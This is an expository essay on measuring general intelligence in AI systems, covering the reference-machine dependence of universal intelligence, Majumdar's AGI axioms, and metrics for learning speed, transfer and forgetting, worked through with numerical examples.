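The choice of machine matters little when the task is only to predict a sequence. An ideal predictor makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, and according to Leike and Hutter, a different machine changes that limit only by a constant. They show that agents that act have no such guarantee, because an agent's assumptions affect which evidence it ever sees.

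Their main construction starts with any habit that a program could follow, such as always pressing left. They define an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent keeps to the habit, but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.005. An AIXI agent with these weights assigns a probability of about 99% to losing all future reward if it breaks the habit, so it expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from breaking it. If it expects more than 0.01 from keeping the habit, it sticks to it. It also never discovers its mistake, because both hypotheses predict the same observations as long as it keeps pressing left.

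In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could get stuck predicting only every third bit correctly, while random guessing would get half right. AIXI's universal intelligence, measured with an ordinary reference machine, can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score.

Leike and Hutter can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. They define an environment that gives no reward if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and the maximum reward if it starts with any other. If the reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 and every agent that starts differently scores close to 1. Similarly, for any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, some reference machine puts it near the top of the scale. They conclude that universal intelligence, a measure Hutter helped to invent, is entirely subjective.

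*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an earlier result of this kind. For any environment we choose, there is a reference machine on which every agent's universal intelligence is half its expected reward in that environment, plus at most a tiny amount. If we chose environment C from the example above, the generalist would score about 0.25 and the specialist about zero.

Unequal weights on environments can still give every agent the same score, as in the No Free Lunch theorems. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine that does this for agents that have two possible actions and live for a fixed number of rounds. The machine treats the first bits of each program as a key, with one bit for each round of the agent's life, and swaps the agent's action in every round where the key has a 1. All keys have equal weight, so the agent's choices make no difference to its average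 score. Every computable environment still has a positive weight on this machine.

The theorems prove that rankings can depend on the reference machine, but not that they differ much between ordinary machines. Leike and Hutter designed their machines to cause problems for the measure, and they call them unnatural. Minor changes that Legg and Veness made to the reference machine in their working test had no qualitative effect.

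One proposed fix is to make AIXI explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. In many environments, this would eventually lead AIXI to abandon a bad policy. But it doesn't fix the measure, because in the environment that punishes AIXI's first action, no reward is left for later exploration to find.

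### Simple environments settle nearly the whole score

Even on an ordinary reference machine, universal intelligence is biased towards simple environments, a bias Samuel Allen Alexander objects to in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. An environment that takes more than 100 bits to describe, Alexander's illustrative dividing line, has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰. An agent that did perfectly in a thousand such environments would add less than 10⁻²⁷ to its score. Running a hospital or translating a novel surely takes more than 100 bits to describe, so skill at such tasks would hardly affect the score directly.

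The exact position of the line is debatable, because long programs are so numerous that their combined weight may be noticeable, and how noticeable depends on the reference machine. But there must be a line, because the weights add up to at most 1. A finite list of environments therefore holds all but a thousandth of the total weight, another finite list holds all but a millionth, and so on.

A finite list of tasks dominates every weighted average over infinitely many tasks, whether or not the weighting favours simple ones. Giving more weight to environments of 1,000 bits than to those of 10 bits would only change which finite list dominates. Legg and Hutter could reply that simple environments are a good test of abilities that complex ones also require. This is plausible for agents that learn, but the specialist in environment A shows that an agent can do well in a simple environment without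 any wider ability.

### AGI relative to a task distribution

If the answer always depends on the tasks and their weights, a definition can include them, as Majumdar's does. Under that definition, a system is an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget that limits computation, memory, samples, time and the use of tools.

The system has to satisfy nine axioms relative to these. They cover adaptivity, transfer, breadth, combining tasks, robustness to disturbances, pursuing goals autonomously, benefiting from tools, judging its own chances of success, and staying within constraints. Most of Majumdar's theorems need only the breadth axiom, which requires the system to reach a set score on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

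#### Relativity

Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one task distribution but not under another. To prove it, Majumdar takes one task on which the system does well and another on which it does badly. One distribution puts all the probability on the first task, and the other puts it all on the second. Majumdar then sets the thresholds in the axioms between the two scores, so that the system counts as an AGI only under the first distribution.

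The proof works for breadth, but it doesn't show that the system satisfies the other axioms under the first distribution. The transfer axiom requires earlier experience to raise the average score by a fixed amount. If the system would get the maximum score on the good task without earlier experience, experience can't raise its score, so it isn't an AGI under either distribution. The axiom on tools also requires an improvement, so it causes the same difficulty.

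The conclusion is easy to repair with two assumptions: some system satisfies all nine axioms under some distribution, and the family contains a task on which that system falls short of the breadth threshold. Moving all the probability to that task then makes the system fail the breadth axiom. The repaired theorem is true but limited, because it applies only to systems that fall short on at least one task in the family. A system that meets the threshold on every task satisfies breadth under every distribution.

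#### Fragility

The second theorem is about small changes in the distribution. Majumdar measures the size of a change by the largest difference it makes to the probability of any set of tasks. If a share η of the total probability is moved onto a task that the system fails, the system then fails at least that share of the time. If η is larger than δ, the breadth axiom no longer holds.

Majumdar concludes from this that arbitrarily small shifts can destroy a system's status as an AGI. The proof doesn't support that, because it needs a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate δ, which is fixed. A shift of a given size can't raise the failure rate by more than that size, so a system that currently fails on a share f of tasks still qualifies as an AGI after any shift up to δ − f. If δ is 5%, a system that never fails under the original distribution still qualifies after any shift of up to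 5 percentage points, and a system that fails 4% of the time still qualifies after a shift of up to 1 point. Only a system that already fails exactly 5% of the time can lose its AGI status through an arbitrarily small shift.

For most systems, then, the same arithmetic guarantees stability, at least for breadth. This guarantee may be of little use in practice, because replacing one collection of test questions with another can easily shift far more than 5% of the probability.

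Another theorem, on robustness to disturbances, has a similar flaw. Majumdar argues that the robustness axiom fails if some disturbance does too much damage on any set of tasks with positive probability. But the axiom allows such damage on a limited share of tasks. If that share is 10% and the disturbance does too much damage on 2%, the axiom still holds. The proof is valid only when the allowed share is zero.

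#### The worst case

We could avoid choosing a distribution by requiring a good average under all of them. For a finite list of tasks, Majumdar proves that a system's lowest average over all distributions equals its score on its worst task. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, and putting all the probability on the worst task reaches that minimum. In the example with three environments, when the weights add up to 1, the specialist's average can range from 0 to 1 depending on the distribution, while the generalist's is always 0.5.

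"At least 0.5 on every task in this list" is a clear requirement that mentions no distribution, and the generalist meets it. Majumdar therefore goes slightly too far in inferring that no definition of AGI based on average performance can be independent of the distribution. But such a requirement is harsh and unstable, as Majumdar also points out, because adding one very hard task to the list can ruin any system's result. If the list includes all computable environments, the requirement becomes useless, because one of them gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent's worst score is zero.

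#### Certification

Majumdar's last major result is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI relative to a given distribution, score and budget. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. No general procedure can tell which programs have such a property, and being an AGI in Majumdar's sense is one. Majumdar concludes that an AI system can't reliably certify itself or an improved successor, and that plans for self-improvement that depend on such certificates don't make sense.

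The budget in the definition weakens this argument. Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and much of the difficulty comes from not knowing whether they will stop. Majumdar's systems have limited time and computation. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester can in principle run the system on every task until the budget runs out, then calculate the probabilities and averages, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. It may still apply to a definition without a fixed budget.

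The theorem also rules out only a procedure that is never wrong about any system. A tester can still prove things about a particular system or gather statistical evidence. For example, a system that fails on more than 1% of tasks in some distribution has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks drawn at random from it. A run of 300 successes is therefore good evidence, though not proof, that the system's failure rate on that distribution is low.

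### Four replies and their costs

The problem of rigged machines would disappear if one universal computer were clearly the right reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find one. He imagined moving at random from one machine to another, with moves more likely when the program that translates between them is short. If this process had a stable pattern, the machines it visited most often would be the natural ones, but Müller proved that no stable pattern exists.

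Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. This rule may also fail to keep out bad machines, because Leike and Hutter's own bounds suggest that, for a simple habit such as doing nothing, the translators to and from the rigged machine would be fairly short. Hibbard passes on a suggestion from Legg and Hutter to use the universal machine with the fewest internal states, which would at least settle the choice by convention. Scores would then be absolute only in the sense that everyone had agreed to use the same machine, and simple environments would still dominate them.

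**Tasks could be weighted by difficulty**, so that harder ones count for more, whatever the length of their descriptions. If C is the hardest of the three environments, this gives the reversed weights from the start of this section, and the generalist wins. But difficulty also has to be measured. If the measure is how often existing systems fail, the weights change whenever someone builds a new system. In the original C-test, the difficulty of a letter puzzle depends on the reference machine, and in Hernández-Orallo's 2026 version it depends on the language model that replaces the machine. The weights over an endless list of tasks must also still have a finite total, so a finite number of tasks would dominate, as before.

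**Drop the weights and let environments vote.** Alexander compares agents in pairs. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, and the size of the difference doesn't matter. With a finite number of environments, simple majority voting can go round in circles. Suppose three agents have these scores:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
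| Agent Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X beats Y in two environments out of three, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two, so majority voting across environments gives no consistent ranking. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections, shows that the problem is not limited to majority voting. If there are three or more candidates and finitely many voters, any consistent method that respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of candidates only by how voters rank that pair must let a single voter decide everything.

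Other methods become possible when there are infinitely many voters, which here are environments. Alexander uses one based on an ultrafilter, which sorts all sets of environments into winning and losing ones by four rules. The empty set loses. A winning set still wins if more environments are added to it. The environments shared by two winning sets also form a winning set. For any set, either that set or the set of all other environments wins. One agent is more intelligent than another if the environments in which it earns more form a winning set. The resulting order has no cycles. To avoid a dictator, a single environment that decides every comparison, Alexander uses a "free" ultrafilter, in which no environment wins on its own.

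This removes the dominance of simple environments, but it overcorrects. With a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide a comparison, so an agent that failed every task people will ever set could still count as more intelligent than one that passed them all. Mathematicians know that free ultrafilters exist, but have proved that nobody can write down an example. Different ultrafilters also rank the same agents differently, so the ranking depends on the choice of ultrafilter, as it did on the choice of weights. Alexander welcomes this, arguing that different ultrafilters may capture different kinds of intelligence.

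The most awkward consequence for a definition of generality is Alexander's theorem about teams. One such team is an agent that looks at its first observation and then acts like a chess expert in some environments and like a gifted trader in the rest. Under any choice of ultrafilter, this agent is exactly as intelligent as either the chess expert or the trader, so its extra breadth gives it no advantage over at least one of them.

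One option is to use tasks that people perform, as in Nilsson's employment test or in definitions that refer to the median human. This avoids infinite lists and reference machines, and it gives weight to tasks that matter to us. Majumdar objects that "human level" is not a well-defined standard. People differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of human tasks or way of combining the results. Human abilities are also adapted to a rather narrow environment. People are good at understanding hints in conversation and bad at arithmetic with large numbers, so a list of human tasks would measure similarity to people as well as generality.

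These drawbacks seem easier to accept than the others. A group of testers can publish a list of occupations and decide whether to weight them by hours worked, by wages or equally. Others who disagree can recalculate the average and see whether the ranking changes. But the testers give up Legg and Hutter's hope of a scale that applies to any possible agent, and developers can prepare for the published list. Testers can make preparation harder by keeping the tasks secret and publishing only the method of drawing them, though every round of testing reveals some of the tasks to whoever runs the system.

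## Scoring how fast a system learns a new task

Once testers have agreed on the tasks and their weights, they still need a score for each task. In a measure of adaptability, that score should depend on how quickly a system learns. Testers can calculate learning speed in several ways from the same results, and the choice often determines which system scores higher, though some researchers treat learning speed as a clear metric.

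### One learning curve, six scores

A learning curve gives a system's scores on successive attempts at a task. Suppose systems A and B each make five attempts at a new game scored from 0 to 1.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A tester could take at least six numbers from these curves.

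| | A | B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 0.2 | 0.5 | B |
| Final score | 0.7 | 0.9 | B |
| Average score | 0.58 | 0.60 | B |
| Improvement from first to last | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| Attempts needed to reach 0.6 | 2 | 4 | A |
| Regret | 2.1 | 2.0 | B |

Regret is the total score that the best possible player could expect, minus the system's own total. The table assumes that the best player would score 1 on every attempt, so A's regret is 5 − 2.9 = 2.1. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define regret for language models this way, using the system's expected total, in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. In the coin game from earlier, the learning agent's expected regret was $3.15, the amount by which it fell short of the prepared agent.

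On a single task with a fixed number of attempts, regret ranks systems in the same order as the average score. It is more useful for comparisons across tasks, because the best possible score may be 1 on one task and 0.6 on another. It also shows whether a system has stopped short of the best strategy. If A stays at 0.7, its regret grows by 0.3 with each attempt. However, testers have to know the best possible score to calculate regret, and for complicated tasks usually nobody does.

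Improvement favours systems that start low, because they have more room to improve. A gains 0.5 of a possible 0.8, or 63%, while B gains 0.4 of a possible 0.5, or 80%, so measuring improvement as a share of what was possible reverses the ranking. Squaring all the scores keeps them in the same order but also reverses the ranking, since A then improves by 0.45 and B by 0.56.

Partly for this reason, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, prefer to fix a target score and count the steps needed to reach it. They test programs that search for the best solution to a numerical problem, but their argument applies to learning too. "Twice as fast" has a clear meaning, which "twice as good a score" usually lacks. Rescaling the scores also doesn't change the time needed to reach a target, as long as the target is rescaled too.

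But the ranking depends on which target score the tester chooses. B is the first to reach 0.5, A is the first to reach 0.6 and 0.7, and only B reaches 0.8. The ranking by average score also depends on when the test stops. B leads after two attempts, the systems tie after three, A leads after four, and B leads again after five. Testers also have to choose a unit of time, which could be attempts, single actions (as in the ARC-AGI-3 test), seconds or computing steps.

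### A disagreement between real systems

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in two ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded each attempt at a task separately. The other method gave the model up to three attempts at the same task, had it write a reflection after each failure, and also rewarded early attempts when later ones succeeded. The table shows the percentage of Minesweeper games and simulated online shopping tasks that each version solved within one, two or three attempts. The figures for ordinary training come from the best of four methods.

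| | Minesweeper, 1 | 2 | 3 | Shop, 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Multi-attempt training | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

Ordinary training wins on the first attempt in both environments, and multi-attempt training wins clearly if the model may try again.

The rise from 44.1% to 74.4% may not reflect learning, because even a system that learns nothing has more chances to win in three attempts than in one. If every Minesweeper board were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a system that won 44.1% of the time would win at least once in three attempts on 83% of boards. This comparison is rough because boards differ in difficulty. Part of the gain may come from variety, since Jiang and colleagues found that multi-attempt training produced more varied play than ordinary training.

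There is some evidence that the model also used what it had found out. It solved 80.5% of boards within three attempts when its memory contained only its written reflections, and 69.5% when it contained only the record of its earlier moves. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of memory, so the gap may partly come from differences in training. A cleaner test of learning would compare the model with a copy that gets the same number of attempts but loses its memory after each one.

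### Averaging learning times

Suppose testers score a system by the expected number of attempts it needs to reach a target on a task drawn at random from many. If there is a 1% chance of drawing a task that the system never learns, the expected number is infinite, however quickly it learns the other 99%. The expected number is also infinite for a system that never learns anything, so this score can't distinguish the two systems.

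*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) describes the same problem for programs that solve mathematical puzzles. One program solves 99 puzzles in a second each and gets stuck on the hundredth, while another gets stuck on all 100. If the stuck runs never end, both programs have an infinite average runtime, yet hardly anyone would consider them equally good.

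Leaving out the failures would be worse, because a system that learned one easy task in two attempts and failed on nine others would look faster than a system that learned all ten in five attempts each. Even when every learning time is finite, one very slow task can dominate the mean. If 99 tasks take one attempt each and the last takes 10,000, the mean is about 101 attempts, although no task took close to that number.

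We could average speeds instead, where speed is 1 divided by the learning time. A task that the system never learns then has a speed of zero, and the average stays finite. But averaging speeds can rank two systems in the opposite order from averaging learning times.

| | Time on task 1 | Time on task 2 | Mean time | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady learner | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Uneven learner | 2 | 50 | 26 | 0.26 |

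The steady learner has the better mean time, and the uneven learner has the better mean speed. Both averages are correct, and which one to use depends on what the systems have to do. If each system has to learn both tasks, the steady learner finishes in 20 attempts and the uneven one in 52. If there are many tasks of each kind, equally hard within each kind, and each system spends 100 attempts on each kind, the steady learner learns 20 tasks and the uneven one learns 52.

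A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the times, ranks systems the same way whether they are scored by time or by speed. Here the two systems tie, because 10 × 10 and 2 × 50 are both 100. The mean time is still infinite if a system never learns one of the tasks.

### Time limits and fixed budgets

In practice, every test needs a time limit. The simplest rule is to count a failed run as if it had succeeded at the limit, but this treats a system that would never have learned the task like one that learned it at the last moment. Some contests therefore add a penalty. The 2021 SAT Competition, for programs that solve logic problems, counted each failed run as taking twice the limit.

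Graham and colleagues point out that, under such penalties, a system's average time can fall when the limit rises. Suppose a system needs 10, 10 and 60 attempts on three tasks. With a limit of 50, the third task counts as 100, and the mean is 40. With a limit of 70, the third task counts as 60, and the mean drops to about 27, even though the system learns no faster than before.

Graham and colleagues solve this by converting each time into a value before averaging. The value of success after time t is the probability p at which someone would be indifferent between certain success after time t and a gamble that gives immediate success with probability p and failure otherwise. Immediate success has a value of 1, and failure to finish within the limit has a value of 0. They prove that if a person's preferences satisfy six conditions, such as not being circular and never favoring a later solution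 over an earlier one, then ranking programs by expected value reproduces those preferences. No other value function does this, apart from rescaled versions of the same one.

This removes the infinities, but the values depend on what the system is for. A delivery company needs its routes before the vans leave, while a chip maker can wait much longer for a program to check a design. Averaging speeds also amounts to choosing a value function, and a rather extreme one, because cutting the learning time from two attempts to one then counts as much as learning a task in two attempts instead of never learning it.

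The simplest value function is 1 for success within a fixed budget and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of tasks the system learns in time. The uneven learner scores 50% whether the budget is 5 or 20 attempts, while the steady learner scores zero with 5 attempts and 100% with 20. Hansen and colleagues avoid choosing one budget by plotting the share of problems solved for every budget up to the limit. If two systems' curves cross, neither system is faster overall.

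Majumdar's adaptivity axiom is a fixed-budget measure of this kind. In symbols, it requires that

P(score after N updates ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is the probability over tasks drawn from the distribution, an update is one step of learning within the task, θ is the required score and δ is the share of tasks on which the system may fall short. A task the system never learns therefore costs only its own weight. But the axiom asks only that some number N exist that fits within the overall budget of time, samples and computation. If the budget is generous, a system that needs 10,000 updates passes just as one that needs 10 does.

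A system can also satisfy this axiom without learning anything, if it starts above the threshold θ. Testers could count only tasks on which a system's first score was below θ, but then each system would be tested on a different set of tasks, and a system that already knew the easy ones would be left with the hard ones.

### Training a system to learn

Developers can also use an average of this kind as a training objective, a method known as meta-learning. They draw a task from a distribution, let the system make several attempts, score those attempts, and adjust the system so that it would score higher. They repeat this across many tasks, and the adjustments are meant to improve how the system learns within each one.

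Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as an expected value. Slightly simplified, it is

J = E[G(K+1) + G(K+2) + … + G(H)],

where E is the average over tasks and over chance events within them, G(i) is the reward from attempt i, H is the number of attempts at each task, and K is the number of free attempts at the start that don't count. If K is zero, every mistake costs reward. If K is larger, the system can take risks early on to find out how the task works. The learning phase that Schaul and colleagues proposed for their games has the same effect.

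The choice of K changes the ranking of A and B twice.

| Free attempts (K) | A's total | B's total | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | B |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | A |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | A |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | B |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | B |

Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef. Developers could train it in one kitchen and then let it adjust to a new one. With meta-learning, they would train it in many kitchens, so that it learned to find the pots and spices in a kitchen it had never seen. This takes far more training data, and the robot's way of learning becomes suited to the kinds of kitchen it trained in, so it may learn quickly in another kitchen but slowly in a garden. Meta-learning therefore brings back the problem of preparation, because developers can prepare a system to learn particular kinds of task just as they can prepare it to perform them.

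### DeepMind's adaptive agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, a DeepMind agent that is a well-known early example of large-scale meta-learning. DeepMind trained it in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The tasks have rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a new object might replace them. The agent often can't see some of the rules, so it has to experiment, and combining the wrong objects can make the goal unreachable until the next attempt.

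An attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory until it has finished all its attempts at the task. In training, AdA had between one and six attempts at each task. It practised for about 100 billion steps, which would take more than a century at normal speed. Drawing training tasks at random worked poorly because most were too easy or too hard. The developers therefore used automatic methods to select tasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

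They then tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks, with up to 13 attempts at each. They gave it the number of attempts in advance and scored only the last one, as in the formula with K = H − 1. To make scores comparable across tasks, they divided each reward by an estimate of the best possible score, which was the best result from a copy of AdA trained on the test tasks.

On more than 80% of the tasks, AdA's final score rose with the number of attempts, and the largest gain came from the second attempt. With only one attempt, AdA scored the same as an agent trained with only one attempt. Greater initial skill therefore can't explain AdA's higher scores with more attempts, so they are good evidence of adaptation.

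Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with human players on 30 tasks they had designed by hand. Both median scores improved with more attempts, and AdA's rose at least as steeply as the players'. This supports their claim that AdA adapts about as fast as people in this world, although the players reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores.

AdA had learned how to learn in a particular world and over a particular number of attempts. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not, and such situations were extremely rare in its training. It also stopped improving after 13 attempts. When the developers allowed up to 24 attempts per task in training, it kept adapting for longer, especially with a longer memory.

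### Learning within the context window

Lin and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in 2026. Their models learn within the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, so the neural network's numerical parameters stay fixed during the test. They trained a model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with three attempts at each puzzle and a reward for every success. They tested it on mazes and on Mastermind, a code-breaking game, neither of which had appeared in training. The table shows the share of puzzles that an 8-billion-parameter model solved on its third attempt.

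| | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Multi-attempt training | 0.55 | 0.59 |

A high score on the third attempt isn't enough to show adaptation. But in both games, the success rate of the model with multi-attempt training rose with each attempt, while the rate of the model with ordinary training levelled off or fell. Each attempt's rate is calculated separately, so unlike the rate of success within three attempts, it wouldn't rise merely because the model had more chances.

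In mazes, part of the improvement may come from better exploration. On its second attempt, after failing the first, the model visited an average of 4.69 new positions with multi-attempt training, 4.11 with ordinary training, and 1.64 before either kind of training. Ordinary training also produced most of this increase, so more exploration can't be the whole explanation.

Larger models gained most on the third attempt and little on the first. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, sometimes did slightly worse on the first attempt. A test that allowed only one attempt would have missed most of the benefit. Lin and colleagues report that the 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the two unseen games. To compare model sizes, they used the saved version of each model that did best on the third attempt, which somewhat inflates those figures.

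*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares college students with agents based on Anthropic's Claude models as they learn unfamiliar games. After an attempt with a lower score, the students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The agents' successive attempts were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the students. The best students did better in games that required new strategies, while the agents did better in those that required long sequences of actions or precise calculation. An average over all the games or a final score would hide this difference.

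### Recording four quantities separately

In 2016, a group led from Reykjavik University argued that a single number was the wrong goal. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, observed that most tests of AI measured performance at one point in time, even though adaptive systems are distinctive because they change. They proposed that a proper test should record at least four things:

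- learning rate, or how performance on a task rises with training time
- retention, or how much of what it learned the system keeps
- transfer from one task to another
- interference, or how much the system's performance on old tasks suffers when it learns new ones.

Suppose a system learns a game to a score of 0.9, then spends a week learning a second game, and scores 0.4 when it returns to the first. An identical copy that was idle for the week scores 0.8. Of the 0.5 drop, 0.1 is forgetting that would have happened anyway, and the other 0.4 is due to interference from learning the second game. A learning curve for either game alone would not show this interference.

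Bieger and colleagues accepted averages of learning rate over a class of tasks if testers put the scores on a common scale and corrected for the size and complexity of each task. The average should then help predict how long the system would take to learn another task of the same kind. These corrections require a theory of what makes tasks similar or difficult, which Bieger and colleagues said did not yet exist. They also doubted that any standard set of tests could suit every adaptive system, so they proposed a list of what to measure rather than a finished test.

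AdA illustrates why the four quantities should be separate. It learned new tasks within minutes, but DeepMind cleared its memory after each one. If it faced the same task the next day, it would have to start over.

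## Scoring what earlier tasks contribute

Transfer can be expressed as the experienced system's expected score on new tasks minus the expected score of a baseline that learns them from scratch. It is negative if earlier experience lowers the score.

In symbols, Majumdar's transfer axiom requires that

E[S(experienced)] ≥ E[S(scratch)] + θ,

where S is the score on a new task, E is the average over the task distribution, and θ is a fixed margin above zero. The experienced system has already worked through a set number of tasks, K, drawn at random from the same distribution as the new ones. Majumdar includes the axiom to exclude systems that are only a collection of unconnected skills.

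Random draws can repeat, so the system may have already met the test task. With 20 equally likely tasks and K = 60, the chance of this is 95%, and the difference then mostly measures memory. The axiom also averages over the new tasks but not over the earlier ones, so a system might pass after one draw of K tasks and fail after another. A tester can solve both problems by removing repeats and averaging over many sets of earlier tasks.

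### Five measures from reinforcement learning

The axiom leaves open what the score on a new task is. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe five common ways to compare a learner that has practised an earlier task with one that hasn't. Suppose the two learners have these scores on a new task:

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Total |
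|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With earlier experience | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| From scratch | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

- The jumpstart is the difference on the first attempt, which is 0.3.
- The difference in final performance is zero, because both learners end at 0.8.
- The difference in total reward is 0.9.
- The transfer ratio is the difference in total reward divided by the from-scratch total, or 0.9 / 2.4 = 0.38.
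- The time to threshold, for a score of 0.6, is two attempts with experience and four without, so experience saves two.

Depending on the measure, earlier experience was worth a great deal or nothing. These measures have the same problems as the learning-curve scores they are based on, such as an arbitrary threshold or stopping point. The transfer ratio also changes when every score rises by the same amount. If every attempt earned an extra point, the totals would be 8.3 and 7.4, and the ratio would fall from 0.38 to 0.12. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures and doubt that anyone can rank all transfer methods in a single order.

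The value of transfer also depends on whether the earlier practice is counted. Suppose the earlier task took three attempts and saved two on the new one. If the system had to learn the earlier task anyway, transfer saved two attempts. But if a trainer set the earlier task only as preparation, it added one attempt overall, and it is worthwhile only if it helps with at least one more task. Taylor and Stone found that most of the methods they surveyed ignored the time spent on earlier tasks. Majumdar's axiom also compares only the scores on new tasks, although the earlier practice has to fit within the system's overall budget.

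### Forward and backward transfer

In continual learning, a system learns many tasks in sequence, so a tester can also measure how learning later tasks affects performance on earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the system on every task after it learns each one. The table shows an invented example with three image-recognition tasks. An untrained network has an accuracy of 0.10 on each task.

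| | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning task 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After learning task 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| After learning task 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Forward transfer is the accuracy on each task just before the system learns it, minus the accuracy of an untrained network, averaged over every task but the first. Here it is

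((0.30 − 0.10) + (0.40 − 0.10)) / 2 = 0.25.

Backward transfer is the accuracy on each task at the very end, minus the accuracy just after the system learned it, averaged over every task but the last:

((0.60 − 0.80) + (0.80 − 0.85)) / 2 = −0.125.

The negative sign means that the system has forgotten some of what it knew.

This version of forward transfer is a jumpstart, since it is measured before the system has learned anything from the new task. Other researchers use the same name for different quantities. In *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020), forward transfer is the accuracy just after learning each new task, minus the accuracy of a separate network trained on that task alone. If such networks reached 0.88 on tasks 2 and 3, the system in the table would score −0.005. *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2019) averages the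 accuracies on all tasks the system has yet to learn, without subtracting a baseline, which gives the same system 0.30. A system with no transfer would score 0.10 on that measure.

The same system therefore has a forward transfer of 0.25, −0.005 or 0.30. The second figure measures whether earlier tasks helped the system learn later ones, because its baseline is a learner that also trained on the new task, but from scratch.

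A system can score well on backward transfer without learning much. In one experiment on recognising rotated handwritten digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each of 20 tasks its own small network. Later training did not change the earlier networks, so backward transfer was zero, but average accuracy was only 0.56. Their own method stores examples from earlier tasks and avoids changes that would increase the errors on them. It reached an accuracy of 0.86 and a backward transfer of 0.05, meaning that later tasks slightly improved performance on earlier ones. They recommend using the transfer measures to choose between systems with similar accuracy.

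### The ceiling problem

Transfer scores, like scores for improvement within a task, favour systems that start low, for example when testers measure two systems on the same new tasks, with and without earlier experience.

| | From scratch | With experience | Difference | Ratio | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.33 |

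B scores higher than A both before and after, but A shows ten times as much transfer. Even a perfect score would give B a difference of only 0.15. If the margin θ in Majumdar's axiom were 0.2, A would satisfy the axiom but B could not, whatever it learned.

The difference measures how many extra successes experience brings. On 100 tasks, that would be about 50 for A and 5 for B, which helps in deciding whether the earlier training is worth doing.

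The ratio measures how many times more often the system succeeds, which is a natural measure when the score is something like the number of jobs finished per day. But it is misleading when the from-scratch score is close to zero, because a system that rises from 0.01 to 0.06 has the same ratio as A.

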